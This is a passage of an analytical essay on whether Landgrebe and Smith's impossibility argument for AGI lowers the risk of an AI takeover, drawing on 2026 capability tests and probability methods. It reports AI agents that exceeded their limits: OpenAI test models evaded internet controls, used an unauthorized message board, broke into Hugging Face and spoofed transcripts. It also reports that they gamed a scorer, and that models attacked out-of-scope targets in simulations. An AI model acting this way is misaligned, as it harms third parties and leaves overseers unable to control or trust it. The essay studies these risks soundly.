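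Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI staff's statements that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mostly from people.

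These results support Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment, and they are the best recent evidence for Landgrebe and Smith. But agents without judgment can still be very useful to people who have it. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. Newsroom America reports a claim in an earlier METR study that AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, AI is already speeding up the development of more capable AI, with people supplying the judgment.

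Those people may not be needed for long. One OpenAI researcher said he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he was not at all sure that this would last.

### Attacking networks and working in a laboratory

Hacking skills matter more directly for catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how often models can complete a long attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10.

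Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders watching for intruders and responding to them, so the institute could not tell how the model would do against a well-protected company. Landgrebe and Smith's best defence of the necessity premise relies on opponents who watch and respond in this way.

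The result is still a problem for the impossibility arguments. Hacking takes ingenuity and persistence, but it is hard to name anything a network attack requires that only a human-like mind could supply. The model completed an attack that would have taken an expert half a working week, though nobody would trust it to look after children in a playground. An attacker that succeeds 30 per cent of the time and can try five equally weak, unrelated targets has an 83 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

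A biology trial is more reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted a series of practical tasks of the kind that raise fears about the misuse of biology. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

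AI models had been scoring very well on written biology tests, so this result is a good example of knowledge that doesn't turn into ability. Landgrebe and Smith, who accuse AI researchers of ignoring practical know-how, could fairly cite it as support. But the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. Hong and his colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The study also used models from the middle of 2025.

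Together, the two results suggest that where a task takes place matters most. An agent attacking a network can see immediately whether each command worked, while a novice in a laboratory has to turn text into hand movements and may not find out for days that something has gone wrong. That difficulty protects people for as long as a catastrophe would require skilled manual work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

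In July 2026 AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, mainly an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

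OpenAI let two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unauthorized message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the report also states that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

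The agents do not seem to have been after money, secrets or revenge. OpenAI said at first that the agents had no malicious intent and were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Early accounts suggested that they were looking for the test answers, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept it.

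This comes close to Russell's coffee robot. The agents had a narrow objective, and they broke rules, worked together and entered another company's systems because doing so seemed likely to help them achieve it. The effect on Hugging Face is the same whether or not they "wanted" a high score in the way a student does. But one agent judged that another was acting maliciously and decided not to take part.

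OpenAI decided which days the investigation would cover, as Fortune notes. It could also remove confidential material, though the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, nothing it removed was important to their conclusions. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' records were not always a reliable guide to what the agents had done.

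In September 2026 the UK institute reported similar behaviour in a simulation. It gave models a task with a defined scope and recorded how often they attacked targets outside it. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. One comparison does not establish a trend, but in this case the more capable model was worse at keeping to its instructions.

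### Computing what they were trained to compute

Landgrebe and Smith explain this behavior without assuming that machines understand or want anything. They say an AI model merely computes what its parameters make it compute. In their view, people are as responsible for the output as they were for building Cologne Cathedral, because people chose the data, the design and the training method.

As a claim about responsibility, this fits the Hugging Face incident well, because OpenAI could not reasonably blame the agents for it. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and CyberScoop (2026) reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack.

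The reading also explains much of the pattern in the test results. Developers can train a model very effectively when a program can check its answers, as in coding and mathematics, but they have no such check for a good research question or a sound philosophical judgment. If a model can do only what its training has shaped it to do, it should be strong in the first kind of work and weak in the second, as the test results show. The ARC Prize Foundation, which doesn't share Landgrebe and Smith's views about minds, gives much the same explanation.

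Even the agents' cheating fits this reading, as a case of the reward hacking Kiefer describes. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's impression, though he says most feedback on the model has been negative.

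In other cases the reading only renames the result. When Astra worked out the rules of games it had not seen before, it computed what its parameters made it compute, but that would also have been true if it had failed. The same is true of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face and of the one that refused to help. A company needs to know which outcome to expect before it connects an agent to anything important, and it cannot learn that from a description that fits every possible outcome.

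OpenAI was responsible for the agents but was not in control of them. Its engineers did not intend the attack or know it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and it took OpenAI another four days to find that its own agents were probably behind it.

### How far short of a takeover

None of this was close to a takeover. The agents at OpenAI ran on the company's own computers and were trying to get a better result on a test. Nobody has suggested that they tried to govern anything or to stop people from switching them off. The attack lasted days, the victim detected it, and people regained control of the systems involved. The UK institute's attacks took place in simulations. A takeover would have to survive attempts by governments, armies and millions of people to undo it, and no AI system has faced such opposition.

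OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards in its products would have recognized the incident as unsafe. This is somewhat reassuring about the versions the public uses, though it is the company's own judgment. It is less reassuring about research models, which are usually a company's most capable systems and which, in this case, ran without those safeguards.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Planned Obsolescence*, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last one people get. Nobody can know whether it will be, but the spoofed transcripts give her worry some basis, since a more capable system might be better at hiding what it had done.

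The incident stayed small because the agents pursued a limited goal, depended on OpenAI's machines and failed to stay hidden. Their unreliability probably also limited them, as it does in any long plan with many steps. Weak judgment may partly explain that unreliability, and here Landgrebe and Smith may have identified a real obstacle. But the other barriers depend on what goals companies give their agents, what the agents can access and how closely people watch them, not on whether a machine can have a mind.

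## How far a disputed impossibility proof lowers the risk

Many people who read Landgrebe and Smith will find the case against AGI persuasive without being sure of it. They may know that Simon and Rapaport dispute the premise about emulation, or just that clever arguments are sometimes wrong. These readers aren't justified in concluding that the risk of a takeover is zero, but it would be odd for them to ignore the argument. They need a way to turn their confidence in the argument into an estimate of the risk.

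### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out a method for disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely. Suppose the authors of a safety report put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What they have really estimated is the chance of a catastrophe *if their argument is sound*, because they can't allow for mistakes they haven't noticed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

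P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Say that the argument has one chance in a thousand of hiding a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe would also be one in a thousand if it did. The second half of the formula comes to about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk lies in the possibility that the authors are wrong.

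If an impossibility argument is sound, the risk of a takeover is zero. The overall risk is therefore the chance that the argument fails, multiplied by the risk if it does. Doubt about the argument could raise or lower a middling estimate, but it can only raise an estimate of zero.

Safety arguments sometimes fail. Before physicists started up a new particle collider in New York State, they argued that it could not destroy the Earth, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Anyone alive to look will see a planet that survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

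A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A flaw in Landgrebe and Smith's proof would not show that AGI is possible, and P(X | not A), the probability of a takeover if the proof fails, must allow for the chance that engineers never build AGI for some other reason.

### What 90 per cent confidence leaves

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is 90 per cent confident that the whole argument against a takeover is sound, and that she puts the risk at zero if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't. Her overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 per cent, which is 1 per cent. The argument lowers her estimate by nine-tenths, but a 1 per cent chance of losing control of the future for good is still far higher than the chance of collapse anybody would accept for a bridge.

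The 90 per cent has to cover the premise that a takeover requires AGI as well as the proof that AGI is impossible. Suppose instead that she is 90 per cent confident in the impossibility of AGI but sees only an even chance that a takeover requires it, and that the two questions are independent. The argument is then sound with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent, so it fails with a probability of 55 per cent and the risk is 5.5 per cent.

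Most of her 5.5 per cent estimate comes from doubt about the necessity premise. If Landgrebe and Smith improved their proof until she was certain of it, her estimate would fall only to 5 per cent.

In one way, this calculation understates how much the impossibility arguments lower the risk, because it assumes that machines would be just as dangerous without AGI as with it. If she instead puts the risk at 2 per cent where AGI is impossible but a takeover doesn't need it, and keeps 10 per cent for the case where the proof fails, the total risk is 1.9 per cent.

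Landgrebe and Smith could point out that they also have the will argument. A second argument does help if it is independent of the first. *Probing the Improbable* praises the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. Physicists argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, and that if they did not, black holes that could threaten the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

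The will argument would halve the 5.5 per cent if it had an even chance of being sound independently of the other argument, but the two are not independent. Smith defends both by claiming that nobody can model the relevant human capacity mathematically, and in both he assumes that a machine would need that capacity to be dangerous. Anyone who rejects either claim in one argument will probably reject it in the other.

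### Where the proof enters Carlsmith's estimate

The 10 per cent above was invented, but Carlsmith's estimate is not far from it. In the first version of his report, from April 2021, Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, his term for highly capable machines that plan and understand power: 65 per cent.
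2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65 per cent.
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
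6. The loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

The product is about 5 per cent. In a note added in May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the six steps.

An impossibility proof concerns the first step. If nobody can ever build an APS system, the 65 per cent becomes zero and so does the product. Carlsmith writes that he would feel much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false. He does not defend the 65 per cent in the report, and invites readers with different forecasts to use their own.

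But Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is about AGI, and the first step is about APS systems. The necessity premise comes back here as the claim that nothing could be an APS system without human-like intelligence. A reader who is 90 per cent sure of the proof and sees an even chance of that claim should multiply the 65 per cent by 0.55, which gives about 36 per cent. Carlsmith's original 5.1 per cent then falls to 2.8 per cent. (Strictly, it falls a little less, because his 65 per cent presumably allowed for some chance that such machines are impossible.)

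The decimals are not reliable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each step, his result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also warns that most of the people he talks to about AI worry about it.

He also warns about long arguments. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so an estimate tends to shrink as the number of steps grows. This makes his own figure doubtful, but it also affects Landgrebe and Smith's intelligence argument, which rests on four premises, the last of which is the necessity premise. A reader who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, should be only about 66 per cent confident in all four. If the risk is 10 per cent when any premise fails and zero otherwise, the overall risk is 3.4 per cent.

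### The technical plateau

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. Under a "technical plateau", the science is too hard and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. Under a "cultural plateau", people ban the research. In the other two, very powerful AI arrives, and humanity survives either because the machines' goals allow it or because people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

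Landgrebe and Smith in effect claim that the first story is true. Cappelen and colleagues don't discuss Landgrebe and Smith's book, and mention Dreyfus only in a footnote. Yet they need an argument of this type to make the technical plateau believable, because they are looking thousands of years ahead and only a barrier in principle would last that long. A shortage of training data might delay AI for decades, but somebody would probably get round it eventually.

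They also set a higher standard than Landgrebe and Smith do. A technical plateau in their sense must keep AI too weak to turn on humanity by itself and too weak for terrorists to destroy humanity with it. A proof that AGI is impossible would not establish the second condition, since terrorists might be able to destroy humanity with a program that can only design viruses.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of holding, the probability that humanity perishes is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 0.01 per cent, and at 10 per cent each, it is about 66 per cent. A reader who gives the technical plateau 90 per cent and the other layers 50 per cent gets 1.25 per cent. If doubts about the necessity premise lower her 90 per cent to 45, she gets 6.9 per cent,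 slightly more than someone who doesn't know Landgrebe and Smith's argument and gives every layer 50 per cent.

They think no reasonable person can be very optimistic about all four layers. Someone who believes there is an 80 per cent chance that AI stalls or governments ban it must still be at least 75 per cent confident that one or both of the other two layers will hold to bring the risk down to 5 per cent.

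This way of counting assumes destruction unless one of the named survival stories comes true. For most inventions, nobody has to explain how humanity will survive. The result also depends on how many stories one lists, since adding a fifth with an even chance of coming true would cut the risk from 6.25 per cent to about 3. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there could be other stories but don't calculate their effect. On the other hand, their figure misses some of the takeover risk because it doesn't count a future in which machines rule but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

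### Whether mathematics can give certainty

Landgrebe and Smith would not accept 90 per cent as a starting point. In a passage that the Astral Codex Ten reviewer quotes, they say that nobody can find a way to build AGI "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and the publisher of the second edition describes AGI as impossible "for mathematical reasons". In an interview about the book, Il Sole 24 Ore's *L'intelligenza artificiale non dominerà il mondo* (2024), Smith seems to have no doubt. They think their claim has the same standing as the theorem that there is no largest prime number, which nobody considers only 90 per cent likely.

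Mathematical certainty doesn't carry over to the claims about the world that people combine with the mathematics. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. His arithmetic was sound, but he didn't know that radioactive decay heats the planet, and nor did anyone else at the time. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

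Landgrebe and Smith's premises about brains and what engineers can build are also claims about the world. In their 2026 paper, they call their argument "a claim about the availability of models" and rest it on the mathematics now available to science. Kelvin could have said the same about the physics available to him. Landgrebe and Smith thus come close to conceding Rapaport's objection to the word "impossible".

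Even slight doubt about an impossibility argument keeps the risk above zero. If the risk of a takeover is 10 per cent when the argument fails, a reader has to be 99.999 per cent confident in the argument to put the risk at one in a million. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. A disputed argument that combines philosophy, biology and mathematics is surely no more reliable than that. If it has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the risk of a takeover is one in ten thousand. Governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids, although the chance of a large one hitting the Earth is about one in ten million a century.

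Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can be perfectly certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they say that not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two chances cancel out. Landgrebe and Smith might say that the chances cancel out for AI too. However, risk researchers have described ways in which building powerful machines could lead to disaster, and nobody has described a way in which dropping a pencil could.

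### Figures that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are only guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and records of small impacts. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and no theory to base an estimate on.

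The guesses also differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38 per cent. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds.

A forecaster's record cannot settle whom to believe either, because somebody who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent, even when the true chance is one in a million. They calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts by one common scoring method and around a trillion by the Brier score.

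Their objection also applies to the method in *Probing the Improbable*. Its formula requires the probability that a model is wrong and the size of the risk if it is, and the model can't be used to estimate either number. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how large that risk would be.

All this is a good reason to distrust anybody who says that the risk is 5.5 per cent rather than 2 or 10, but no reason to believe that it is zero, which is a far more confident estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that the result would describe today's AI rather than the technology people fear.

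Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of guesses that reasonable people reject. They don't mind private individuals making such forecasts. So readers can still form their own view, although they can't expect a parliament to legislate on it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also defends using rough probabilities in public decisions, citing the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers warned NASA's managers not to launch it in cold weather. They didn't have many statistics either, but the managers had to decide, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. Doing nothing is also a choice, and rough estimates are often all we have. The comparison is limited because NASA could have waited for a warmer day with little loss, while holding back AI for years could mean giving up a great deal.

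A single figure can also hide what somebody believes. The reader who arrived at 1 per cent thinks it most likely that there is no risk at all. Bates makes the related point in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that a few very dangerous possibilities can pull an average upwards. His best estimate is about 1.6 per cent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. Such a description of the world may well be right, but the average still matters for deciding what to do, just as people insure their houses against fire even though most of them expect that their house will never burn down.

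### What the worry costs

Worrying about AI takes time and money that people could spend on other dangers. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer notes that engineered viruses and 13,000 nuclear warheads already exist, and wonders about the time spent writing and reading about AI at all. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, fear that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with the harm AI does to society now.

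A disputed proof can change which risk a funder puts first. Suppose that a foundation estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 3 per cent this century and the risk from AI at 10 per cent, and gives most of its money to AI. If its directors read Landgrebe and Smith and become 90 per cent confident in the whole argument, their figure for AI falls to 1 per cent, below the figure for pandemics. If they then decide that the necessity premise has only an even chance of being true, their figure for AI rises to 5.5 per cent and is again the larger. They should also consider how much good their money would do, since it may do more against a danger that people understand. Doctors know how to stockpile vaccines, but nobody is sure how to make a very capable machine safe.

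The choice is easier when one measure helps in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do good even if the risk from AI were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think these would make matters worse. One of their readers replied that if risk estimates are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make matters worse either, and that governments should also ask whether a policy would be enough if the risk were high.

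Some precautions easily pass the first test. If OpenAI had more securely isolated the agents it was testing in July 2026, it would have prevented a break-in at Hugging Face, whether or not anybody can ever build AGI.
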